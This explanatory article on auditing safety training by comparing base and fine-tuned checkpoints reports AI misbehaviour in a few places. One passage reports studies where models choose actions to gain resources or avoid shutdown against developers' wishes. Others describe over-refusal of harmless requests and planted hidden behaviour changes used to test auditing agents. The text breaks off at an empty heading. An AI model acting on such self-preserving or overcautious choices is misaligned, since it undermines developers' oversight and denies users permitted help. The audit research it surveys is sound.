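# Comparing base and fine-tuned language models to audit what safety training changed

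## Base models, fine-tuned models and the idea of comparing them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the program learns to predict ordinary writing, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been trained to act as an assistant. During post-training, developers train the base model further until it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. This produces a fine-tuned model, the kind people use in a chat window. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful, dishonest or otherwise unwanted behaviour.

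Safety training can change more than its designers intended. A model trained to decline questions about poisons may also decline questions about garden plants, or answer them worse than before. Anyone with both the base and fine-tuned models can look for these effects by giving them the same inputs and examining where their outputs differ.

### How a chat model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, where z_i is the logit of token i. For example, three candidate tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the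 text and repeats the step. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole passage as the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Pretraining raises that product for real text by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the logits. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. The base model is an earlier checkpoint, and the fine-tuned model is a later one from the same line of training.

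Most companies don't publish the details of this process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception and provides the data and checkpoints for every stage. The larger Olmo 3 base model, with 32 billion weights, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected code, mathematics and question answering, and the other on long documents. The selected data already included some instructions and worked reasoning, so even a "base" model may have had a little training in what an assistant does. These three stages took about 47 days, and post-training the first reasoning version took about nine more.

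Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for tracing what a model saw in training, defines this stage as training with the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on pairs of prompts and good responses. The model learns to answer a prompt instead of just continuing the text.

Preference training uses pairs of whole responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better and the other as worse. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. The preferences need not come from people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, every preferred response came from a large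 Qwen 3 model and every rejected response from a very small one.

The third stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, scores responses with a test instead of opinion. The model attempts a problem and a small program checks the result. In Olmo 3, the mathematics checker gives 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not, while the code checker runs the submitted program against test cases. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers chose this method because every prompt allowed an unambiguous check, so they did not need a reward model, whose errors might drown out the training signal. For open-ended conversation, which cannot be checked this way, Olmo 3 used an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the response.

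Developers partly choose how far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of its starting checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues left this penalty out of their reinforcement learning to allow freer updates.

Post-training has many goals besides safety, including mathematics, coding, chat and tool use. In the data for the Olmo 3 chat version, safety prompts make up 110,295 of 2,152,112 in supervised fine-tuning, about 5%, and 26,671 of 259,922 in preference training, about 10%. The reinforcement learning data has no safety category. Yet when the team extended reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300, its score on their safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6, so safety behaviour can evidently shift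 during training on other things. Comparing the base model with the final one therefore shows the effect of post-training as a whole. Tying a change to the safety examples requires checkpoints from between the stages.

### One question, two models

In an invented example, someone types "How do I get rid of a wasp nest in my shed?" The base model continues with "How do I stop wasps from coming back? Do wasps reuse old nests? What is the difference between a wasp and a hornet?" The fine-tuned model replies that wasp stings can cause dangerous allergic reactions, that nobody should disturb a nest, and that a pest controller can help.

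Neither reply tells the person what to do about the nest, but for different reasons. The base model's problem is format: it treated the question as the opening line of a page of frequently asked questions, which is a plausible guess about text from the web. If the same question appeared in an advice column, followed by the word "Answer", the base model might explain that the job is best done after dark, when the wasps are in the nest and slow. The fine-tuned model has the format right but withholds the steps, which is a matter of willingness. Whether it could still give the advice about darkness is a matter of knowledge, which this reply doesn't show. These two outputs alone are not enough to conclude that safety training removed a piece of practical knowledge, or that the base model never had it.

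Real models behave much like this. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described asking the base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, since it was predicting text that fit the pattern of a random web page. InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. Lambert gives an example in which the base and fine-tuned models visibly contain the same knowledge. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model built on it, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

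### What can happen to an ability

One influential view holds that fine-tuning changes almost nothing except the format of a model's answers and its willingness to give them. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining and so could teach little that was new. Lambert holds a similar view and points to OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid only the post-training.

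The argument from small budgets is weaker now. For Olmo 3, nine days out of 56 is about 16%, well above 2%, though days are only a loose measure of computation. The chat version of its 32-billion-parameter model scored 12.7 on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, after supervised fine-tuning and 67.8 after reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may be latent ability that the training brought out, but we cannot tell how much from the scores alone.

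Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at some tasks. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some academic language tasks, a loss it called an "alignment tax", and that mixing a little of the original pretraining data back in recovered most of it. In trial runs for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added safety examples to a standard training mix, and a coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Adding examples of precise instruction-following lowered the score to 14.6, so the drop does not seem specific to safety data.

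A model's internal states can also contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference. Post-training had the opposite effect with true and false statements that contained a negation. Every model's internal states separated true from false almost perfectly, but several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. Better answers after post-training therefore need not mean that a model has learned a new fact.

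The question for an audit is what post-training did to each ability the base model had, and what it put there that was not there before. Answering it takes some elicitation, meaning effort spent on getting a model to show the best it can do, through better prompts, examples or a little extra training. Five verdicts cover the possibilities:

- Untouched: the fine-tuned model does the task as well as the base model, once differences of format are set aside.
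- Suppressed: the ability is absent by default but returns under elicitation.
- Distorted: the model still uses the ability, but its answers lean systematically in a new direction.
- Degraded: the ability stays weaker than the base model's even under elicitation.
- Added: the fine-tuned model can do something that elicitation does not bring out of the base model.

The wasp reply fits at least three of these, and deciding between them needs further tests on both models.

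### An idea from compiler testing

Software engineers worked out the basic method decades ago to test compilers, which translate programs written by people into instructions a machine can run. An engineer can automatically generate any number of small test programs, but somebody then has to work out what each one should do. Testers call whatever provides that answer an oracle, and a good oracle for random programs takes a lot of work to build.

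*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) described a method, developed at the computer maker DIGITAL, that avoids much of the work of testing software. Testers give the same program to several C compilers and compare the results, so nobody has to write down the right answer beforehand. If one result differs from the rest, the program may expose a bug. One program that revealed a fault contained the condition "if (1.1)". C treats any nonzero number as true, but one compiler treated 1.1 as false. Computers ran huge numbers of tests, and people looked only at the few that produced a difference. McKeeman compared this to particle physicists sifting millions of dull events for a handful of interesting ones.

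A difference between two compilers' results was only a possible bug, since the C standard leaves some choices open and two correct compilers may choose differently. McKeeman also proposed a method similar to auditing language models, in which a tester runs a new compiler alongside the one it replaces and flags every result that has changed, whether the new result is right or wrong.

Base and fine-tuned models fit this scheme, with the large exception that they are meant to respond differently. Two C compilers are meant to agree, and mature ones disagreed on very few tests. Because post-training is intended to change a model's responses, a base model and an assistant will disagree, at least in wording, on almost any open question. The base model's output is also no standard of correctness. Comparison makes changes easy to find, but somebody still has to judge which of them matter.

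### Why compare two models instead of testing one

Researchers usually examine a language model with a fixed evaluation, which is a set of prompts and a scoring rule written in advance. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* that such tests detect only what they were designed to measure. A test of dangerous chemistry questions will show whether the fine-tuned model refuses them, but not whether its answers on other subjects have changed. In model diffing, the study of the differences between two models, researchers collect the differences first and then work out what they mean. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on ordinary user requests, they found that the newer version used tables in 13.9% of its responses and the older in 0.7%, an undocumented change that few people would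 have written a test for.

With a second model, an auditor can also see what is normal. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, the interpretability team planted small changes in a model's behaviour, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or Python code indented by two spaces instead of four. Each change appeared only under a set condition, such as when the prompt mentioned an animal. The team compared two nearly identical auditing agents, both language models. One could question both the altered and the original model, while the other could question only the altered one. The agent with two models did better in almost every combination. In one run it reported the change of indentation, though it missed the link with animals. The agent with one model instead reported that nearly all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby, which may well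 be true but was not the planted change. Two-space indentation is valid Python, so nothing marks it as a change unless the auditor can compare it with the original model's code. The advantage applies to subtle changes, which the team chose to test because single-model auditors often caught the blatant ones.

Attributing a behaviour to post-training also requires comparing the assistant with its base model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which tests whether post-training makes models invent more references, uses openly released models for this reason. When a company offers a model only through an online service, there is no base version to compare it with, so nobody can separate the effect of post-training from that model's peculiarities. Some developers now release the checkpoints needed for this comparison. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints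 from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Comparing models produces leads that need further investigation. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares the internal features of models, presents diffing as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", to be followed by rigorous validation. It describes diffing as a complement to evaluations and to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

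### The steps of an audit

The procedure of Kempf and colleagues shows the core of the work. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model listed the differences within each pair of responses, software grouped similar differences together, and a language model summed up each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A does this more than Model B". An LLM judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 prompts that had played no part in forming them. An audit of what safety training changed needs more at both ends, because it starts from models that are supposed to differ and has to finish with a verdict on each ability:

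1. Choose two checkpoints from one line of training, and present the inputs so that each model can handle them.
2. Decide beforehand which kinds of disagreement count as findings.
3. Assemble the inputs: ordinary prompts, versions of a prompt that differ in one controlled respect, and prompts from a deliberate search for disagreement.
4. Run both models and record their answers and, where possible, the probabilities they give to each next token.
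5. Triage the disagreements, which means reducing, grouping and ranking them so that people examine the important ones first.
6. Run the same procedure on models with a known, planted change, to learn how much it misses and how often it raises a false alarm.
7. For each finding that survives, try to elicit the ability from both models, and only then call it untouched, suppressed, distorted, degraded or added.

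## Choosing a fair pair of checkpoints

When a base model and a chat model respond differently, safety training may be the reason. But the difference may also come from how the auditor presented the prompt, from post-training on unrelated subjects, or from safety material in the base model's pretraining data. A fair pair of checkpoints rules out as many of these other explanations as possible.

### Getting the base model to answer

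In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found that base models given a bare question tend to repeat it, make up more questions, add background, or answer it unhelpfully. If an auditor marks such output as a failure, the score mostly reflects the format of the prompt. Lin and colleagues also compared base and chat models token by token, and tried several ways of getting proper answers from a base model without changing its weights.

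The simplest method is a template, which works like the word "Answer" in the wasp example. The auditor puts the question under a heading such as "Query" and ends the prompt with the heading "Answer". The headings also mark where an answer ends, so software can cut the text when the model starts another "Query".

Worked examples give the model a pattern to follow. The auditor places a few questions with short, plain answers before the real question, which makes the model less likely to repeat itself or drift off topic. In a more elaborate version, software picks the most similar examples for each new question from a store of 800,000.

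URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment", uses the same three examples every time. Their answers imitate a chat assistant, with a friendly opening, a detailed reply (often a numbered list) and a closing remark. The examples follow a system text, which contains general instructions to be helpful, respectful and honest. The whole prompt is 671 words long.

The team tested these methods on 800 ordinary prompts and 200 harmful ones, and OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, a small base model from Meta, with its chat version for comparison:

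| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy | Safety | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, template only | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Base, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 | 87 |
| Base, examples picked for each question | 3.98 | 4.00 | 2.17 | 157 |
| Base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 200 |
| Chat version | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 247 |

With the template alone, the base model scores a point lower on helpfulness than the chat version. With URIAL, it scores slightly higher than the chat version, with no change to its weights. An auditor who used only the template would have credited post-training with an improvement that a better prompt also produces.

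The safety scores call for caution, however, because URIAL's system text forbids harmful answers and allows the model to refuse, and one of its three examples shows a refusal to help someone torture a friend. A base model given this prompt no longer shows how it behaved before safety training. Removing the refusal example doesn't solve the problem. On the larger Llama 2 70B, the system text with only a harmless example about renewable energy still produced a safety score of 4.88, against 1.50 for the template alone.

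An auditor can probably leave out the safety instructions without making the base model's answers much worse. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) retested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. For the base model Mistral 7B v0.2, omitting the instructions made no clear difference. The style of the sample answers mattered much more. Answers without their questions worked almost as well as the full examples (6.94 against 6.99 on the first turn), while answers taken from unrelated kinds of question lowered the score to 4.13. A reasonable prompt for a safety audit therefore has a template and a few well-written answers to harmless questions of the kinds under test.

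Even with a good prompt, a base model usually scores lower than its fine-tuned version. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B with URIAL scored 6.84 on the first turn and 4.65 on the second, while the fine-tuned version scored 8.29 and 7.42. Two-turn examples raised the second-turn score of the similar Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, but its fine-tuned version scored 7.73. Adding more single-turn examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. A base model's poor performance late in a conversation is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

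It is safer to give each model the format it handles best than to give both the chat format that the fine-tuned model expects. Chat formats use special tokens to mark whose turn it is, and the base model may never have seen them. When Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, simple prompts did far better than the usual post-training templates. It is also worth running the fine-tuned model again on the base model's prompt. If a disagreement disappears in this second run, the difference in format probably caused it.

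### Narrowing the cause to one stage

To trace a change to a particular stage of post-training, an auditor can compare the checkpoints saved after each stage. The 32-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3 scored 92.1 on its developers' safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 88.9 after preference training and 89.5 after reinforcement learning. The model was already behaving safely by the end of supervised fine-tuning, so an auditor looking for side effects should start with that stage.

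Comparing checkpoints from each training stage can also show that safety data is an unlikely cause of a change. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the 7-billion-parameter chat version scored 16.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 20.7 after preference training and 14.1 after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning data had no safety category, so safety examples are unlikely to have caused the final drop. With only the base and final models, an auditor could not have ruled them out.

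This reasoning depends on knowing which checkpoint each model was trained from, and the names can be misleading. Ettinger and colleagues trained the chat version of Olmo 3 from the reasoning version, after that model's supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model, because this improved the chat model's scores. At the 7-billion-parameter size, the reasoning data included 89,642 safety prompts, and the chat data added its own. Two rounds of training on safety examples therefore separate the base model from the supervised chat checkpoint, although the two appear consecutive. The team ran reinforcement learning for the chat model from two preference-trained candidates and kept the better result, so the starting point of that last step also needs checking.

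*Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compares base, supervised and further-trained checkpoints from seven model families. One of these families, InternLM2, has two releases that could be mistaken for the base model. According to the documentation, the supervised version was trained from InternLM2-Base, while the release named simply InternLM2 had received additional pretraining. Using InternLM2 as the base would mix the effects of that pretraining with those of fine-tuning. In other families, the base model comes from a different organisation. Nemotron-Cascade, for example, starts from a Qwen 3 base model. An auditor should therefore identify the base model from the documentation rather than from its name.

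### Twins trained with and without safety data

A single training stage still mixes safety examples with mathematics, code and chat. To isolate the effect of the safety examples, a developer can train two models from the same checkpoint with the same settings, and include the safety data for only one. Ettinger and colleagues did something close to this in small trial runs on older OLMo 2 checkpoints, once with a chat recipe and once with a reasoning recipe. Besides the loss in coding already described, the safety examples lowered a score for following precise instructions from 61.7 to 56.0 in the chat recipe, but raised it from 35.7 to 40.9 in the reasoning recipe. The effect of safety data evidently depends on the rest of the recipe, so a result from one pair may not hold for a model trained differently.

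In these trial runs, the twin with safety data also had more examples in total, and any extra data might shift a score. In the reasoning recipe, safety examples lowered the coding score from 35.4 to 31.7, but examples from Aya, a multilingual collection, lowered it to 30.5. A fairer comparison would give both twins the same amount of training, with neutral examples replacing the safety examples in one of them.

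Leaving out all the training data labelled "safety" may not remove all safety training. Many of the ordinary chat answers in Olmo 3's training data came from other assistants, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Those models have learned to refuse some requests, and a model trained on their answers can learn to refuse them too.

Two fine-tuned checkpoints can also differ in something narrower than whether their training included safety data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples, with identical settings, and varied only the form of the safety answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in a test called XSTest when it was trained on answers that opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, and 71% when the answers gave only the reason. Removing the stock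 refusal left its compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. Because all of these runs include safety data, the comparison isolates the effect of the opening refusal, not that of safety training as a whole. Each model needed only 1,280 examples, so this kind of comparison can be done with little data.

### When the base model has already had safety training

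Base models are now often trained on some safety data, although the term suggests that nobody has yet tried to make them safe. Olmo 3's second pretraining stage used 100 billion tokens, of which about 6% were instructions and about 8% were worked reasoning. Some of the instructions came from the supervised data for Tülu 3, an earlier chat model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Safe Data* that this supervised data includes two safety collections. The Olmo 3 base model was therefore very probably trained on some refusals.

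*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters whose training text differed in what it said about AI. The models were tested on scenarios with two possible actions, including a misaligned one that might help an AI gain resources or avoid being shut down against its developers' wishes. Before any post-training, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for a model whose developers had filtered out most discussion of AI. It was 51% when invented documents about badly behaved AIs made up about 1% of the training text, and 9% when the same amount was about well-behaved AIs.

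The invented documents covered the same kinds of scenario as these questions, which might make the results look too good. But on a separate set of questions, for which the team wrote no documents, the good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples had no effect. Both sets of questions asked the model to pick one of two written options, which may not predict what it does in open conversation.

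Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised and preference training, including safety examples. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. An auditor who compared only the base and final versions of the second model would find almost no improvement, and might conclude that its developers' safety work had failed, when they had done most of it before the base checkpoint.

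Li and colleagues built safety into pretraining more directly. They split web text into passages of about 100 words, used a small classifier to judge each one "Safe" or "Unsafe", and inserted that label after the passage. After each "Unsafe" label, they added an end-of-text marker to teach the model to stop there. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text. With matching supervised fine-tuning, it resisted attacks better than a model with ordinary pretraining. In an audit, a base model like this is a poor stand-in for one without safety training, because pretraining already taught it to label text as safe or unsafe.

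Developers can also remove knowledge before the base checkpoint. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained small models on texts about invented drugs and their effects. When they deleted every text that mentioned an unsafe effect, accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. A base model trained this way and its fine-tuned version would both lack the knowledge, so the audit would find no difference between them.

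An earlier pretraining checkpoint can fill part of this gap. With the intermediate checkpoints that Ettinger and colleagues released, an auditor can compare Olmo 3 from before the second pretraining stage with the finished base model and with the chat version. For most other models, the base checkpoint shows only what the model was like before post-training. The kinds of pair support different conclusions about safety training:

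| Pair | What it can attribute | What it cannot attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Base and final model | A change to post-training as a whole | A change to safety examples in particular |
| Checkpoints before and after one stage | A change to that stage, which makes safety data an unlikely cause if the stage had none | A change to one kind of data within a mixed stage |
| Twins with and without safety data | A change to those safety examples in that recipe | The same change in a model with another recipe |
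| Twins with different safety answers | A change to the wording or structure of the answers | The overall effect of safety training |
| Base models with and without safety material in pretraining | A change to that material | Anything that later safety training did |

### Sampling settings, sample counts and length

Even with the right pair, the settings for choosing tokens can create a difference between the models. One such setting is temperature, a number that the software divides the logits by before computing probabilities. A low temperature favours the likeliest tokens, and at zero the software always picks the top one. Zhao and colleagues found that the quality of a base model's answers varied strongly with temperature, while the fine-tuned version did well at every setting they tried. At temperature zero, with a penalty on repeated tokens, the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61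 on the first turn without any examples, close to its 7.00 with URIAL. A shared setting that suits the chat model may therefore put the base model at a disadvantage. It makes sense to report results both at a shared setting and at each model's best setting.

One answer per prompt is rarely enough, because a model may refuse a request in one sample and comply in the next. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether telling Olmo 3 that it was in a safety evaluation changed its behaviour. They took seven answers per prompt, one at temperature zero, three at 0.4 and three at 0.8. With 20 requests in several wordings, this gave 840 answers per model, but a single request accounted for 29 of the fine-tuned model's 48 harmful answers. More samples of the same request would not have fixed this. Burnat and Davidson estimated that a reliable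 test would need between 103 and 884 different requests, depending on the comparison.

Published scores also vary between runs. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations three times on 14 models, the typical standard deviation was about 1.5 points for GPQA, a test of hard science questions, and 0.2 for MMLU, a broad knowledge test. A one-point change between stages could easily be noise on GPQA but is less likely to be noise on MMLU.

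Length can distort a comparison even more. In Burnat and Davidson's test, the Olmo 3 base model's answers averaged 433 tokens and the fine-tuned model's 31, so a judge looking for harmful content had 14 times as much text to search. Burnat and Davidson used an LLM judge for both models because simple software that counted stock refusal phrases did not work on the base model's output. Cutting the base model's text where its answer ends and setting the same length limit for both models removes some of the imbalance. An auditor should still report the lengths, since LLM judges also tend to prefer longer answers.

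### Who can get the checkpoints

In late 2026, auditors have the best access to models whose developers publish every training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, used stage-by-stage checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers downloaded them in September and October 2026 without having to ask permission. They also recorded the exact version of each file, which is useful because developers can replace files under the same name. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, from September 2026, adds another complete set of training stages, with the settings and data mixtures for each. Tice and colleagues have also released their models, so others can study the effects of safety material in pretraining.

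Access is less consistent for open-weight models, whose developers publish the finished weights but may not publish earlier checkpoints. Access can vary even within one family. Qwen 3 has a public base model with 8 billion parameters, but Ettinger and colleagues noted in late 2025 that the 32-billion version had no public base model. When Burnat and Davidson chose models from four open-weight families in 2026, they found only one family, Olmo 3, with a base and fine-tuned pair that met their size and licence requirements.

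Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to get the base checkpoint of a model offered only as an online service. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues obtained the GPT-4 base model through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which let them compare it with the public GPT-4. That model is now several generations old, and outsiders may not be able to get the base checkpoints of today's frontier models. Companies can run the comparison on their own models if they have kept the earlier checkpoints. Outsiders without access have to work with smaller open models, and can't assume that a frontier model changed in the same way.

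## Deciding which disagreements count

Even a fair pair of checkpoints will disagree on many prompts, often because the developers intended it. Developers want fine-tuning to make the model refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but they probably don't want it to make the model refuse to list garden plants that are poisonous to dogs.

### The oracle problem

Deciding which changes are faults is an example of what software testers call the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. The paper describes an oracle, which makes this judgement, as sometimes partial, giving no verdict on some inputs, or probabilistic, giving a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

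Compiler testers avoid much of the problem by comparing programs that are supposed to agree. Similarly, when testers update a program, they run the old tests on the new version and treat the old version's output as correct.

Barr and colleagues point out that this shortcut fails when the requirements have changed, because the old output is now wrong for some inputs. The tester then needs a combined oracle:

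- If the new requirements cover an input, judge the output by the new requirements.
- Otherwise, judge it by the old oracle.

Safety training changes the requirements for some prompts. When a prompt falls under the developer's safety policy, the auditor should judge the fine-tuned model by that policy, whatever the base model did. On other prompts, the fine-tuned model should do at least as well as the base model. It is often unclear whether the policy covers a prompt, such as a question about poisonous plants, so a disagreement between the models only indicates a possible problem. The auditor needs another oracle to determine whether there is one.

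### Differences that the rules permit

Compiler testers face a milder form of this problem. They get false alarms wherever the C standard leaves a choice open, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. When two compilers disagreed, McKeeman's software rebuilt the test program with checks around its arithmetic, reran it, and discarded the test if a check found a violation of the standard. This removed many of the false alarms. The test programs also printed only a few significant digits of decimal numbers, to hide unimportant rounding differences.

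Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, avoided most false alarms by testing compilers on programs that each have a single meaning. Their tool, Csmith, generates these programs at random. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, which make a program meaningless, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options. Csmith's programs contain no undefined behaviour, and their results don't depend on any unspecified choice. Each program prints one number calculated from its variables. If the number differs between two compilers, at least one has a bug, and with three or more compilers a majority vote suggests which. The team reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Some permitted differences remained, such as the size of an integer, so the team compared only compilers that matched on these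 points.

Most chat prompts, like the programs that Csmith avoids, can have more than one correct result. A request for help with a letter to a landlord has many acceptable answers, and one model may give several of them on successive tries. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured how often very different answers can all be acceptable. The researchers generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. LLM judges checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In a sample of 1,000 requests on which the models strongly disagreed, the judges found that all five answers complied 17.9% of the time. One such request was for instructions to build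 a gun from household items for self-defence. Every model refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

An auditor could follow Csmith's example and use only prompts with a single right answer, such as arithmetic problems. This would prevent most false alarms but leave out advice, refusals and tone, which safety training often changes. McKeeman's treatment of decimals suggests a compromise, which is to reduce each answer to a few properties, such as whether the model answered, whether a stated dose is correct and whether there is a warning, and compare only those. The audit can then find only differences in the chosen properties. If the auditor recorded only refusals, for example, the self-defence answers would all look the same.

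### Where a verdict can come from

Some outputs are wrong whatever the task. McKeeman noted that a crash is never the right answer from a compiler. A language model that returns nothing, or repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit, has also failed. Software can detect these failures easily, but they are only a small part of what an audit looks for.

#### Known answers

For mathematics, programming and factual recall, the auditor can compare each answer with a known correct answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested 27 student programs this way. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each test compared a program's 241 yes-or-no results with those of a 28th program, called the "gold" program, which had already gone through several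 million tests.

The reference can be wrong, as Knight and Leveson acknowledged. A strict comparison can also reject a correct answer. In an earlier experiment on the same problem, some programs seemed to fail only because they calculated in a different order and rounded differently. Similarly, a strict checker would reject "one half" from a language model if the reference answer were "0.5". This probably affects base models more, since nobody has trained them to present answers in a standard form.

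#### A written policy

An auditor can use a behaviour policy to judge cases that have no answer key. OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), argues that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". In one of its examples, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides the plan, and an answer that first asks the user to consider the ethics of the business violates the policy. If a base model writes the plan and its fine-tuned version lectures the user, an auditor working from this policy would count the lecture as a fault. The auditor also has to separate hard rules from defaults, such as tone, that users can override.

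But policies can contradict themselves. Zhang and colleagues found requests for risky information that had a plausible research use. Refusing them broke the rule to assume good intentions, and answering them broke the safety rules. Other rules are too vague to settle a case. The Model Spec called for an objective point of view, but people disagree about what counts as objective when a company asks whether to charge less in poorer regions.

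Many rules are also hard to test. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including AI companies' policies, financial regulations and laws. A panel of three language models judged that an assistant could obey or break only 489 of them in a single response. Rhodes and Singer then left out 88 of these because testing them would have meant requesting content that AI providers prohibit. All but one of the 88 came from AI companies' own policies. An audit of safety training needs to cover these rules, so the auditor may need the developer's permission to test them.

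#### A statistical test

Where there is neither a right answer nor a clear rule, an auditor can still test whether two sets of sampled answers differ by more than chance. Gao and colleagues developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to check which model an online service was really running. The test uses a measure of similarity between answers, k, such as the number of positions at which two answers have the same character. It then estimates

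E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are answers from one model, y and y′ are answers from the other, and E means the average over many samples. If the two models produce the same distribution of answers, the result should be close to zero. A large value means that answers resemble others from the same model more than they resemble answers from the other model. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a simpler method, which measures one feature of the text and applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to see if its distribution differs between the two sets.

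Testing a specific claim about how a base model differs from its fine-tuned version is more useful than testing whether their whole answers differ. A test on whole answers will almost always find a difference, which the auditor already expects, and it doesn't show whether the difference is an improvement. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) tested specific claims in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. One language model read about 20 pairs of responses and described how the two models being compared differed. Another received the description and a new response, but not the name of the model that wrote it, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the response fitted each side of the description. Pope and colleagues accepted the description only if these scores separated the two models better than chance. They also corrected for testing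 many descriptions at once, aiming to keep the expected share of false discoveries at 5% or below.

This procedure can report no differences when two models differ little. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences passed the test. On prompts that asked the models to complete text about people and other named subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, and these described vaguer and less accurate answers from the altered model. A description that passes helps tell the models apart, but it may combine several claims, some of which may be wrong.

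#### An LLM judge

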